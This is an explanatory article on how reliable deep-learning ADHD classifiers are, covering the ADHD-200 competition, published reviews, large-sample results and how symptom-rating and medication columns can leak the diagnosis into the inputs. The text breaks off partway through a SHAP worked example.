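# How far to trust deep-learning classifiers for ADHD trained on small clinical and brain-scan datasets

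## How ADHD is diagnosed and how a classifier learns to copy the diagnosis

Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) begins in childhood and involves inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity that interfere with daily life. In *Machine learning in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, Cao, Martin and Li (2023) report that it affects roughly 5 to 8% of children worldwide and that symptoms last into adulthood in about 60% of them. For well over a decade, researchers have trained computer programs called classifiers to label a person as having ADHD or not, using questionnaire and background data, brain scans, or both. Many recent classifiers are deep neural networks, and their developers often report accuracies of 85 to 99%, but larger samples and stricter tests have given results much nearer to chance. Knowing where the labels come from helps in judging which figures to believe.

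### The clinical diagnosis

There is no single test for ADHD, according to *Diagnosing ADHD*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency. Clinicians use the criteria in the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (DSM-5). The manual lists nine symptoms of inattention, such as losing things or failing to finish schoolwork, and nine of hyperactivity and impulsivity, such as leaving one's seat or blurting out answers. A diagnosis requires at least six symptoms from either list for children up to 16, and at least five for anyone older. The symptoms must have lasted at least six months and be inappropriate for the person's stage of development.

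The symptom count is only Criterion A of the five that *Breaking down the attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder construct to build a valid diagnosis* examines one by one. Criterion B requires that several symptoms appeared before age 12, and Criterion C requires that several occur in at least two settings, such as home and school. Criterion D requires that the symptoms clearly impair social, school or work life. Criterion E rules out cases that another mental disorder explains better, which is hard to judge because sleep problems, anxiety, depression and some learning disabilities can all look like ADHD.

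ADHD has three presentations. A person who reaches the required symptom count only for inattention has the inattentive presentation, one who reaches it only for hyperactivity-impulsivity has the hyperactive-impulsive presentation, and one who reaches it for both has the combined presentation. The previous edition of the manual, DSM-IV, called these subtypes, and the term remains in the older datasets.

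An ADHD diagnosis is a judgement that a trained person reaches by weighing other people's accounts of a child's behaviour. Clinicians ask several people because no one person sees the child in every setting. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends asking parents, teachers and other adults who look after the child. These adults often fill in a rating scale, a questionnaire that scores how often each behaviour occurs. In England, the national clinical guideline, NICE's *Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* (2018), requires a trained specialist to make the diagnosis from a full clinical and psychosocial assessment, a developmental and psychiatric history, and reports from observers. Rating scales can help, but the guideline advises against diagnosing from them alone. In 2024 NICE added an optional computer test, QbTest, to help the specialist assess children aged 6 to 17.

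### Why people want an objective test

That procedure is slow. In Britain, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) found hundreds of thousands of people waiting for an ADHD or autism assessment. It also warned that an inaccurate diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment and hide the real cause of a person's difficulties.

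People who build classifiers tend to begin by objecting that interviews and checklists are subjective. *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN*, a 2026 paper on a brain-scan classifier, makes this objection and adds that the reliability of these instruments depends on how well the raters are trained. Clinical researchers would also like a biomarker, meaning a measurable biological sign of the disorder. *Identification of diagnostic and therapeutic biomarkers for attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder* says one might allow earlier diagnosis, help tell the presentations of ADHD apart, and provide a more consistent measure of severity.

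*ADHD Diagnosis and Treatment in Children and Adolescents* (Peterson, Trampush and Maglione, 2024), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found several promising diagnostic tools, including parents' ratings, but their performance varied widely between studies and the evidence was generally weak. The agency judged biomarkers, brain scans and EEG (recordings of electrical activity at the scalp) more harshly. According to its summary, as reproduced by the medical reference service epocrates, no one had prospectively replicated a result with the same measure in an independent sample.

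### What the classifier has to learn from

A typical classifier learns from examples that each pair a set of inputs with a label, which is a diagnosis already made by a clinician or trained interviewer. The label is the only thing in the data that marks who has ADHD. *Frequency-specific static and dynamic neural activity indices in children* describes how children were assessed at Peking University, one of the sources of the field's main dataset. Assessors there used two standard psychiatric interviews, a structured one run by computer (C-DIS-IV) and a semi-structured one that also covers accompanying disorders (K-SADS-PL). A network trained on the Peking children learns to reproduce those assessors' diagnoses.

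An accuracy of 95% therefore means that the program's answer matched the clinicians' diagnosis in 95 of 100 cases. The other five count as errors, even if the program was right. NICE warns that ADHD is probably under-recognised in girls and women, so a study could recruit a girl with undiagnosed ADHD as a healthy control. Classifying her as having ADHD would count as an error, and if she were in the training data, training would push the network towards classifying similar girls as healthy.

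These programs are objective only in the sense that the same input always gives the same output, which no panel of clinicians can guarantee. They still copy the clinical judgement that their developers call subjective. A good copy could be useful if it were faster or cheaper, and Cao and colleagues suggest one modest use, picking out the interview questions that matter most.

### ADHD-200 and the other datasets

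Much of the brain-scan work rests on a collection called ADHD-200. Research groups at eight sites pooled scans they had already collected and released them in 2011 for a competition to predict diagnosis. The most accurate entry, by Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, used no brain data. Their paper, *ADHD-200 Global Competition* (2012), gives the total as 973 people. Entrants received data on 776 of these people, with diagnoses, for training. The organisers' paper, *The ADHD-200 Consortium* (2012), reports that 491 of the 776 were "typically developing", the field's term for children without a diagnosis, and 285 had ADHD, all aged 7 to 21. The organisers withheld the diagnoses of the other 197 people and used them to score the entries.

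Each person had two kinds of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Structural MRI shows the brain's anatomy in detail. Resting-state functional MRI (fMRI) records slow changes in blood oxygen, an indirect measure of brain activity, while the person lies in the scanner with no task.

The mix of participants differed greatly between sites. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Brown and colleagues give for the 668 training participants whose fMRI scans passed the curators' quality check.

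| Site | Controls | ADHD, combined | ADHD, inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University | 116 | 29 | 49 |
| New York University | 91 | 64 | 33 |
| University of Pittsburgh | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Kennedy Krieger Institute | 58 | 15 | 5 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Oregon Health and Science University | 36 | 17 | 11 |
| NeuroIMAGE (Netherlands) | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 429 | 141 | 98 |

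The eighth site, Brown University, appears only in the held-out set. After the competition, the organisers published the held-out diagnoses for everyone except Brown University's 26 people, so Brown and colleagues ran their later tests on the remaining 171. The table omits the hyperactive-impulsive presentation because the collection had only 11 such people and the organisers ignored them.

Sample sizes differ between papers, so it helps to check which people a study included. Sato, Hoexter and colleagues (2012) used 929 scans in *Evaluation of Pattern Recognition and Feature Extraction Methods in ADHD Prediction*, while the site table in *The ADHD-200 Consortium* adds up to 904.

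The dataset also has a table of phenotypic data, meaning recorded facts about a person other than the scan. Each person has one row, with columns for site, age, sex, handedness, several IQ scores, ADHD symptom scores, whether the person has ever taken ADHD medication, and the diagnosis. The diagnosis follows DSM-IV, according to NITRC, the archive that hosts the data. Another column shows whether curators marked each fMRI scan usable or questionable when they checked its quality. They marked 108 of the 776 training participants questionable. For the 197 held-out people, the organisers withheld the symptom scores, medication history and diagnosis.

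The data in these columns are inconsistent and incomplete. Sites used different IQ tests, and NeuroIMAGE supplied no IQ scores for its training participants. It also recorded handedness on a continuous scale, while the other sites used a code of 0, 1 or 2. Among the 668, medication history is missing for about 31% of controls and 40% of people with combined ADHD. Recruitment also narrowed the sample. *A shared neural basis underlying psychiatric comorbidity* reports that participants needed an estimated IQ above 80 and no neurological or other chronic illness, and had to stop any stimulant medication at least 24 to 48 hours before the scan.

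Four other sources come up often:

- The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study (ABCD) follows nearly 12,000 US children from the age of nine or ten.
- ENIGMA-ADHD pools brain scans from research groups in many countries.
- The Healthy Brain Network offers MRI, EEG, voice and video recordings, genetics and activity-monitor data on young people.
- A small public EEG set covers 61 children with ADHD and 60 controls.

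### One person's data, from row or scan to label

A hypothetical ten-year-old boy in ADHD-200 is right-handed and has a performance IQ of 104. If the classifier uses the phenotypic table, his row needs little preparation. Brown and colleagues rescaled every column to run from 0 to 1, so on an age range of 7 to 21 his age becomes (10 − 7)/(21 − 7), or about 0.21. They replaced missing values with the column's average or its most common category. The resulting short list of numbers contains his features, which are the classifier's inputs.

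His fMRI scan takes more steps to process. In the pipeline that Sato and colleagues used, software drops the first four images, corrects for head movement and warps the images to fit a common template. It then subtracts signals from white matter and cerebrospinal fluid, and keeps only fluctuations between 0.009 and 0.08 cycles per second. An atlas divides the brain into 400 regions. Sato and colleagues used the averages of several measures of local activity within each region as features. Many other researchers use functional connectivity, which is how strongly the activity of two regions rises and falls together during the scan. With 400 regions there are 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs, and each pair adds one number to the boy's data.

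The classifier converts the features into a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the logistic classifier that Brown and colleagues entered in the competition, each feature *x* has a weight *w*. The program multiplies and adds, with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This example uses two categories, ADHD and control, although the competition asked for three. If the boy's sum *z* is 0.4, his score *p* is 0.60. A threshold turns the score into a label. With the same boy and the same model, a threshold of 0.5 gives the label ADHD and a threshold of 0.7 gives the label control.

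Training sets the weights. For each person, the program computes a loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the label. The usual choice is −ln *p* for someone with an ADHD diagnosis and −ln(1 − *p*) for a control. The boy's score of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51 if clinicians diagnosed him with ADHD and 0.92 if they did not. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the total loss over everyone, and repeats this many times. The same scan pushes the weights in opposite directions depending on whether the clinician diagnosed ADHD. The diagnosis affects the weights only through this loss, unless an input column also contains it.

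### Dense, convolutional and recurrent networks

A deep network adds layers between the features and that last step. Like the logistic classifier, each unit in a dense layer takes a weighted sum of all its inputs and passes the result through a simple curve. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs, so the network can represent combinations, such as a low value on one feature mattering only when another is high. The added layers require many more weights. A first layer of 100 units reading 79,800 connectivity values has almost eight million weights, which have to be set using data from 668 people.

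A convolutional network, a type well suited to images, slides a small filter across the whole scan and records how well each patch matches the filter. A filter three points wide in each direction has 27 weights, plus a constant. The network uses these same values everywhere instead of giving each point in the scan its own weight. Early layers pick up edges and textures, and later layers combine them into larger patterns.

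A recurrent network processes its input as a sequence. At each time point of an fMRI scan or EEG recording, it combines the new values with a summary of what came before. The two common kinds, LSTM (long short-term memory) and GRU (gated recurrent unit), add gates, which are learned controls on how much of the summary to keep and how much to overwrite. *Artificial intelligence in ADHD assessment*, a 2025 review, describes recurrent networks applied to EEG, eye-tracking paths, reaction times and speech. *Robust Multi-Site ADHD Classification via GraphSAGE-Based Functional Connectivity Modeling from rs-fMRI* lists two designs that combine convolutional and recurrent layers on ADHD-200 scans, one from 2019 and one, DeepFMRI, from 2020.

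A recurrent network can also take a row of the phenotypic table as input, one column per step. But age, sex and IQ have no natural order, so the network's memory has no change over time to track. Using a recurrent network on such data needs some other justification, and the obvious baseline is a plain logistic classifier.

### Measuring agreement with the clinicians

A network with millions of weights can memorise the people it trained on, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will do on new people. Cao and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to divide the data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set kept aside until the end. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct labels on people whose data was not used to fit the model, where "correct" means matching the diagnosis on file.

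When a dataset has few people, a single test set is small and its result depends on luck. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. Brown and colleagues split their 668 participants into ten groups of 66 or 67, trained on nine groups, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. The average of the ten results is the cross-validated accuracy. They compared dozens of models this way, then tested the best one on the 171 held-out people, because the top score among many models is partly due to luck. Cao and colleagues complain that many studies stop at cross-validation.

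Accuracy alone hides which kind of mistake a network makes. A confusion matrix separates them. Suppose a test set has 40 people with an ADHD diagnosis and 60 controls:

| | Diagnosed with ADHD | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Network flags | 30 | 12 |
| Network clears | 10 | 48 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with ADHD whom the network flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people without ADHD whom it clears, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all people it classifies correctly, here 78 of 100, or 78%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 77.5%. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are close in this example, but they can differ more. A program that labeled everyone as not having ADHD would score 60% accuracy on this test but 50% balanced accuracy, which is the score expected from guessing regardless of class sizes.

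All four figures depend on the threshold. At a lower threshold, the network might flag 36 of the 40 people with ADHD but clear only 33 of the 60 controls. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, while specificity would fall to 55% and accuracy to 69%. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with ADHD gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The test set above has 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. If the person with ADHD has the higher score in 2,016 of them, the AUC is 0.84. Changing the threshold does not change the AUC, because it does not reorder the scores. The AUC measures only ranking, so a good AUC does not guarantee usable labels. A network that ranks people well but scores all of them above 0.5 will flag everyone at a threshold of 0.5.

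## What accuracy to expect from past competitions, reviews and large samples

A new ADHD classifier will probably label 60 to 70% of people who weren't in its training data correctly, if roughly half of them have the diagnosis. A classifier that uses only brain scans will probably do worse in a large sample, with an AUC of about 0.6. These expectations come from one public competition, three reviews and two large datasets. An accuracy of 95% could be genuine, but the classifier's developers would have to explain why it did so much better than the others.

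### The 2011 competition

The ADHD-200 competition is a good place to start because the test diagnoses were withheld, so no entrant could tune a model to them. Fifty teams said they would compete and 21 submitted predictions, according to *The ADHD-200 Consortium*. Teams earned one point for each correct label (control, combined or inattentive) and half a point for correctly identifying ADHD but giving the wrong presentation, for a maximum of 195 points.

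The official winner was a team of statisticians from Johns Hopkins University, with 119 points and 60.51% of labels correct. Eloyan, Muschelli and colleagues (2012), in *Automated diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactive disorder using magnetic resonance imaging*, describe the entry as a majority vote of four models. Each model combined scan features with age, sex, handedness, IQ and site. The entry cleared 94% of the controls but found only 21% of the people with ADHD. Working back from the published percentages gives roughly these counts:

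| | Diagnosed with ADHD | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Entry flags | 19 | 6 |
| Entry clears | 69 | 101 |

Balanced accuracy is therefore about 58%. A program that labels everyone a control would have a specificity of 100%, higher than the one the organisers called "a fantastic result". It would also have been right about 107 of the 195 people, or 55%. A commenter on *more on the ADHD-200 competition results*, a post on the neuroscientist Yarkoni's blog, had worked with the UCLA/Yale team and pointed out that labelling everyone a control would have beaten half the entrants. The UCLA/Yale entry came fourth with an accuracy of 54.87%, which is exactly 107 out of 195.

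The organisers described the results more favourably because they compared them with assigning the three labels at random, which they put at 33% to 38.75% accuracy. All but one team beat that. The average entry scored 49.8%, below the 55% for calling everyone a control. The 55% baseline is more useful for judging the entries, since anybody can reach it without data. Entries also did much worse on people from sites missing from the training data, averaging 40.2%, compared with 54.1% at familiar sites.

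The highest score in the competition came from Brown and colleagues at the University of Alberta. Their entry earned 124 points and got 62.52% of labels right with a logistic classifier that used site, age, sex, handedness and three IQ scores, but no brain scans. In a comment on Yarkoni's *brain-based prediction of ADHD* (2011), Brown explained that the team had tried many scan-based methods and had run the no-scan model only as a control. Brown found it "very frustrating" that none of the scan-based methods did better.

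The team's paper reports ten-fold cross-validation results for the simpler task of separating ADHD from controls. The best model that used no scan data reached 75.0% accuracy and the best scan-based model 70.7%, while calling everyone a control scored 64.2%. Several scan-based models labelled every training participant correctly but did no better than that baseline on new people.

The organisers did not let the Alberta entry win. Their results page, which Yarkoni quotes, listed it under "Interesting Observations" and called it "not consistent with intent of the competition". The Child Mind Institute's press release, *Johns Hopkins Team Wins ‘ADHD-200 Global Competition’* (2011), said Hopkins had the most points "of the eligible competitors" but acknowledged further down that Alberta had scored higher. The winners were uneasy about the decision. Their guest post, *SMART thoughts on the ADHD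 200 Data Analysis Competition* (Caffo, Eloyan and colleagues, 2011), said the organisers had disqualified Alberta. They sympathised with the aim of getting many people to work on the scans, but thought the rules were too vague about what counted as using them.

The organisers attributed Alberta's success to differences between people with ADHD and controls that had nothing to do with scans. In the training data, 79% of the people with ADHD were male, against 53% of the controls, and their average IQ was 106, against 114. The organisers list age, sex, handedness and IQ as the inputs, but Brown and colleagues also used the site, which Caffo and colleagues call a key determinant of how well the entries predicted.

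Alberta beat Hopkins by only four correct labels out of 195, too few to show that using scans made the predictions worse. Caffo and colleagues make a similar point about luck in the rankings, and add that the scoring rewarded entries that called most people controls. But no team's scans visibly improved on a few easily collected personal facts. Colby, Rudie and colleagues (2012), who also entered, found the same in *Insights into multimodal imaging classification of ADHD*, reporting "only modest classification performance" from imaging. Their model using personal characteristics alone reached 62.7%, and their model using several kinds of scan data reached 55%.

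The Hopkins team did see a gain from scans before the deadline. On an internal test of 184 participants set aside from the training data, scan features raised one model's score from 71 to 75% and another's from 73 to 78%. The four models in the final vote scored between 72 and 78% on that test, but the combined entry earned 61% of the points on the organisers' sealed test. Part of the 78% was probably luck, because the team had tried as many as 200 methods and used the same 184 people to choose between them.

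### Three reviews of the published studies

The competition results looked poor compared with earlier published results. Brown and colleagues list twelve earlier studies that used fMRI to diagnose ADHD or other psychiatric conditions, with a median accuracy of 86% and a median sample size of 39 people. Most of those studies separated only two groups, which is easier than separating the competition's three, but the difference in sample size also matters, and later reviewers examined it.

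*Classification Accuracy of Neuroimaging Biomarkers in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (Pulini, Kerr and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 69 studies with between 10 and 1,177 participants. About half used MRI and most of the others EEG. The reviewers first checked whether each study had tested its model on people whose data had not been used to build it. Forty-one studies (59%) had done so. Another 11 had used the test participants' data to choose features, which inflates accuracy, nine had no separate test data, and eight did not give enough detail to tell.

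Among the 41 independently tested studies, the quarter with the largest samples averaged 68.1% accuracy and the quarter with the smallest averaged 84.5%. Studies without independent testing averaged 83.6%, about the same as the smallest independently tested studies. On the reviewers' fitted curve, accuracy falls by about 25 percentage points between 10 and 1,000 participants. This decline appeared in MRI studies but not in EEG studies, although only 11 of the 41 studies used EEG.

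More training data should make a classifier better, so the decline needs an explanation. One possibility is selective publication. Suppose every classifier in the field has a true accuracy of 68%. A team that tests on 40 people will measure an accuracy of 80% or more about 7% of the time by luck, while a team that tests on 400 people will almost never do so. If small teams publish only when they get 80% or more, the published small studies will all report at least 80%, while the large ones will report about 68%.

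Large studies may also report lower accuracy because they pool people from several clinics and scanners, while a team recruiting 20 children can choose similar ones. Brown and colleagues make this reasonable argument in defence of the low competition scores. However, they also trained and tested scan-based models within single ADHD-200 sites, where participants and scanners vary less, and on average the models did no better. That makes differences between sites less likely to be the main cause, though participants within a site still differ a good deal.

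Zhang-James, Razavi and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and MRI-based Diagnostic Models for ADHD*, reviewed only MRI studies and found that cross-validation gave higher accuracies than a held-out test set. The version they posted in September 2022 covers 55 studies, of which 31 reported only cross-validation and 23 used a held-out test set, nearly always from ADHD-200. Five papers in their table, including the Hopkins team's, report both accuracies. The held-out accuracy was lower by 6, 7, 16, 16 and 17 percentage points. Someone judging a classifier who has only its cross-validated accuracy can reasonably subtract 6 to 17 points before comparing it with anything else.

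The largest review, a 2026 preprint titled *Can neuroimaging-based machine learning deliver reliable ADHD classification?*, covers 236 EEG and MRI studies. Overall accuracy across the studies was 87%. Reported accuracy was higher in smaller studies and in those that used EEG, gave participants a mental task during the recording, or recruited younger people. Very few studies included people with other psychiatric conditions, so the typical study tested only whether a model could tell children with ADHD from healthy children.

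The 87% average pools studies regardless of their size or how they tested their models, and the preprint warns that many used validation procedures prone to overfitting. Pulini and colleagues' 68.1% comes from the largest of the studies that passed a check for independent testing. It may still be somewhat too high, because when a paper reported several models, Pulini and colleagues recorded the best one, as did Zhang-James and colleagues.

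### The largest samples

The largest single test used ENIGMA-ADHD's measurements of brain anatomy from 4,183 people. In 2021, Zhang-James and colleagues trained and tested a dense neural network on these data and obtained an AUC of about 0.62. The held-out test sets contained 179 young people and 320 adults, and half of each group had ADHD.

Results from the ABCD study were similar, with an AUC of 0.576 from imaging data and 0.613 after adding clinical variables. Results from smaller subsets of the same study can look better. Zhang-James and colleagues list a 2022 paper by Stanley and colleagues that reported 71% held-out accuracy for a convolutional network trained on 254 ABCD participants, half with ADHD.

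Most papers report accuracy instead of AUC, so it helps to convert one into the other. Assume that the scores of people with and without ADHD each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the centres of the two curves are *d* standard deviations apart. Write Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Then, for two groups of equal size:

AUC = Φ(d / √2), and best possible accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

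| Classifier | AUC | Distance *d* | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, imaging | 0.576 | 0.27 | 55% |
| ABCD, imaging and clinical variables | 0.613 | 0.41 | 58% |
| ENIGMA-ADHD, brain anatomy | 0.62 | 0.43 | 59% |
| Hypothetical classifier with 90% accuracy | 0.965 | 2.56 | 90% |

The last two columns are calculated from the AUC by assuming that scores follow bell curves, which real scores will not do exactly. Even so, the groups would have to be about six times as far apart as the ENIGMA network found before a classifier could reach 90% accuracy.

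The AUC is so low because individual brain measurements differ little between people with and without ADHD. In the first version of their review, from 2020, Zhang-James, Hoogman and colleagues summarise the ENIGMA comparisons of the two groups. Several brain regions were smaller on average in children with ADHD, but by only 0.11 to 0.19 standard deviations, and there were no significant differences in adolescents or adults. By the same formula, a single measurement that differs by 0.19 standard deviations gives an AUC of 0.55. A network can do better by combining many such measurements, but they overlap in what they measure, which reduces the gain.

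A difference this small can still be real and worth studying. Caffo and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary drug trial in which 8 of 50 treated patients lose their symptoms, compared with 1 of 50 on placebo. The drug works, but the best prediction for every patient, treated or not, is still that the symptoms will continue, so knowing who took the drug does not improve accuracy. In the same way, a paper can show that ADHD brains differ on average without giving any reason to expect a useful classifier. Likewise, a classifier's poor accuracy does not show that there are no average differences, and Caffo and colleagues object to anyone citing the competition as proof that brain scans have no value for ADHD research.

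These large samples do not cover every kind of model. The ENIGMA network took a table of regional measurements as input, and as of 2020 the ENIGMA-ADHD sites had not pooled their raw images. A convolutional network trained on whole scans, or a model that uses fMRI, might find something the table leaves out. Developers who make that argument need to support it with a large sample of their own.

### Whether the methods have improved

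The best argument for expecting more from a new model is that accuracy has risen over time. Zhang-James and colleagues found that held-out accuracies rose with year of publication, and in the abstract of the published article they name better machine-learning methods and better handling of unequal groups as the likely causes. The 2026 preprint also reports a substantial rise. This trend should be taken seriously because held-out tests are stricter than other tests and the methods have changed. Entrants in the 2011 competition had no convolutional networks designed for brain scans, and researchers have since learned to reduce the number of features before training.

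The evidence that accuracy rose is weaker than the abstract suggests. In the discussion section of the 2022 version, Zhang-James and colleagues say they cannot tell from their analysis which of the changes, if any, raised accuracy. They also found no significant difference between convolutional networks, support vector machines (an older method) and other models, though only 11 studies used convolutional networks. The overall rise in that version appears after they excluded the ENIGMA study as an outlier because it was so large and its accuracy was so low.

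The trend in held-out accuracy over the years also weakened as studies were added. If accuracy were unrelated to year, a trend as strong as the one in the 2020 version, which had 49 studies, would appear by chance about 3 times in 1,000. For the 2022 version, the figure was 43 in 1,000. Pulini and colleagues, whose 69 studies included EEG, found no connection between year and accuracy.

Comparing different papers' results on the same people is one way to look for better methods. Many researchers have tested on the 171 competition participants whose diagnoses later became public. The table in the 2022 review lists seven such papers, apart from Brown and colleagues'. Accuracies were 55, 67 and 67% in the three from 2012, and 70, 69, 67 and 61% in the four published between 2016 and 2019. (The 55 and the 61 are balanced accuracies, for which guessing scores 50%.) Another paper from 2019 reached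 71% on 162 people, probably from the same group.

So the best result on this test rose from 67% to about 70% in seven years. Brown and colleagues had already reached 69.0% on the same 171 people in 2012, using personal characteristics and no scan. One percentage point here is less than two people, so at most, some of the newer methods have caught up with that no-scan model.

The very high held-out accuracies in the review's table come from much smaller test sets. A 2017 paper reports 93% on 28 people, and a 2020 paper reports 85% on 16. Results on groups this small vary widely in both directions. One 2014 method scored 73% on 11 people from the Kennedy Krieger Institute and 37% on 41 people from New York University.

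Repeated testing on the same 171 people could by itself produce a small rise in reported accuracy. Once the diagnoses were public, anyone could test a model on them, adjust it and test again, and papers normally report the best-scoring version. Suppose 20 teams each build a model whose true accuracy is 65%. With 171 people, luck typically moves a score up or down by about 3.6 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent scores would average about 72%. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller than this seven-point gain, but the improvement to be explained is only three or four points.

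Selective publication could also raise published accuracy. A researcher whose model scores 66% has little reason to write it up when earlier papers report 70%, and a journal has little reason to accept it. Each new paper then has to beat the last, so published accuracy rises whether or not the methods improve. No one knows how many weaker results went unpublished, so any estimate of this effect's size is a guess.

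To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to run the 2012 methods and the newest ones, unchanged, on several hundred people whose diagnoses no developer had seen. The newer methods would keep their lead if methods have improved, but would lose most of it if the rise came from reuse and selection. A model that uses no scans should be tested on the same people, because a scan-based model that only matches it has no practical value. To measure selective publication, researchers would need to register their studies before seeing the results and then report every study.

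ENIGMA-ADHD and ABCD are the closest to such a test so far. They offered far more data than the competition, yet models trained on them still had AUCs near 0.6. Better methods therefore probably don't explain most of the rise, at least for models that use measurements of brain anatomy. For networks that use whole scans or fMRI, the question remains open until someone tests them on a large group of new people.

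## Checking whether the inputs already contain the diagnosis

If a classifier scores far above 70%, its list of inputs is the first thing to check, because a single column can explain the result. If a clinic would not know an input's value before diagnosing a new patient, using that input is a form of leakage, which means that the model is developed with information it would not have about a new patient. If the assessors who supplied the labels used the input to decide on them, the model can score well by repeating part of their procedure.

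### Sorting the ADHD-200 columns

This table applies both questions to the ADHD-200 phenotypic data, for a model meant to help with children waiting for a first assessment.

| Columns | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, handedness | Usable | Any clinic knows them, and assessors do not diagnose from them |
| Verbal, Performance and Full 4 IQ | Usable if the clinic tests IQ first | Many children arrive without an IQ score |
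| Full 2 IQ, IQ Measure (which test the site used) | Doubtful | They can reveal the site, and some sites had only controls |
| Site, scan-quality ratings | Doubtful | They can be related to the diagnosis for reasons other than ADHD |
| Inattentive, Hyper/Impulsive, ADHD Index | Forbidden, unless the model's stated job is to score questionnaires | They are symptom ratings, which assessors use to diagnose |
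| ADHD Measure (which rating scale the site used) | Forbidden along with the ratings | Its main use is to interpret them |
| Medication status | Forbidden | Treatment follows diagnosis |
| Secondary diagnosis | Forbidden | It comes out of the same assessment |
| Participant ID | Forbidden | The number means nothing for a new patient |

The ratings can be extremely close to the label. *Towards interpretable machine learning models for diagnosis aid* (Itani, Rossignol and colleagues, 2019) describes how New York University chose its participants. Children entered the ADHD group only if a psychiatric interview gave that diagnosis and their parents' answers on the Conners Parent Rating Scale produced a T-score of at least 65. (The average T-score for children of the same age and sex is 50, and the standard deviation is 10.) Controls needed a T-score below 60 and no psychiatric diagnosis. Nobody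 could score between 60 and 65, so a program given the T-score used for selection could label every participant correctly with a threshold of 62. A secondary psychiatric diagnosis also identifies a participant at this site as having ADHD, because controls could not have any psychiatric diagnosis.

Medication status is less complete but still informative. From the percentages that Brown and colleagues give for their 668 training participants, about 68 people had taken ADHD medication, and 59 of them had ADHD. A program that flagged those 68 and called everyone else a control would classify 479 people correctly, or 71.7%, slightly better than the 70.7% of the best scan-based model in the same paper. The program would be useless in a clinic, because hardly any children waiting for a first assessment have taken ADHD medication.

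A column can also reveal the diagnosis simply by containing a value. Full 2 IQ is one of the dataset's two estimates of overall IQ. Among the 668 participants, controls with a Full 2 score average 112, while neither ADHD group has any scores. Brown and colleagues name the University of Pittsburgh as a source of these scores, and all 66 training participants from Pittsburgh were controls. Filling the gaps with the column's average does not remove the clue, because almost any other value still marks a control.

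The competition's organisers guarded against the most serious form of this problem by withholding the test participants' symptom scores and medication status, so no entry could rely on them. Brown and colleagues' later models, which used no scans, also left out these columns. But the training file still contains them, so researchers who download it and make their own split will have the symptom scores in both the training and test sets unless they delete them.

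### A network with 99% accuracy

*Enhancing Psychologists' Understanding through Explainable Deep Learning Framework for ADHD Diagnosis* (Rehman, Lin and Heldal, 2026; first published in *Expert Systems* in 2024) reports 99% accuracy in separating ADHD from controls and 94.2% in separating controls from the three presentations of ADHD. The network, HyExDNN-RNN, passes each person's row of phenotypic data through two dense layers, two recurrent layers and a small dense layer before the output.

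The data are 473 ADHD-200 records: 291 controls, 116 people with combined ADHD, 61 with inattentive ADHD and 5 with hyperactive-impulsive ADHD. For the two-class task, Rehman and colleagues trained on 75% of the records and tested on the rest, about 118 people. For the four-class task they trained on 80% and tested on about 95. They compared eight models:

| Model | Two classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
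| Decision tree | 96% | 85.1% |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 96% | 87.2% |
| XGBoost (trees that correct earlier trees' errors) | 97% | 88.5% |
| LSTM | 90% | 83% |
| Dense network | 90% | 93% |
| LSTM with GRU | 95% | 82% |
| LSTM with plain recurrent layers | 97% | 86% |
| Dense with recurrent layers (HyExDNN-RNN) | 99% | 94.2% |

The decision tree's score is the most informative because a tree labels people using only a series of yes-or-no questions about single columns, such as whether a rating is above 60. If it can label 96% of people correctly, the inputs must contain information that nearly determines the diagnosis. The 99% network made one error on its test set, and its lead over the tree amounts to about four people, which is a small difference for ranking models.

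There is little reason to credit the recurrent layers either. Rehman and colleagues suggest that the LSTM models did badly on the four-class task because "this ADHD data is not sequential", yet they list sequential processing as an advantage of their own network.

The paper's dataset description includes the Inattentive, Hyper/Impulsive and ADHD Index ratings, medication status and secondary diagnosis. Rehman and colleagues never list the final inputs, so it is unclear whether medication status and secondary diagnosis were among them. The three ratings certainly were, because they appear in the paper's analysis of which inputs the network used, as does the participant ID.

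Rehman and colleagues filtered the inputs by treating two columns as redundant when their correlation was above 95%. This removes columns that duplicate each other, but it does not test whether any column duplicates the diagnosis.

The ratings matter even more in the four-class task, because the symptoms they measure also determine a person's presentation. A network that has the Inattentive and Hyper/Impulsive ratings can largely determine the class from which ones are high.

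### What SHAP and permutation importance reveal

The analysis uses two methods to find which inputs affect a model's output. The first, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), assigns each input a share of the difference between one person's score and the model's average score. It calculates these shares by adding the inputs one at a time, recording how far each one moves the score, and averaging over every possible order.

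Suppose a model has only two inputs, an inattention rating and age, and its average score is 0.40. It gives one boy a score of 0.92. The model's expected score is 0.90 given only his rating and 0.44 given only his age.

| Order | Credit to the rating | Credit to age |
|---|---|---|
| Rating first, then age | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 |
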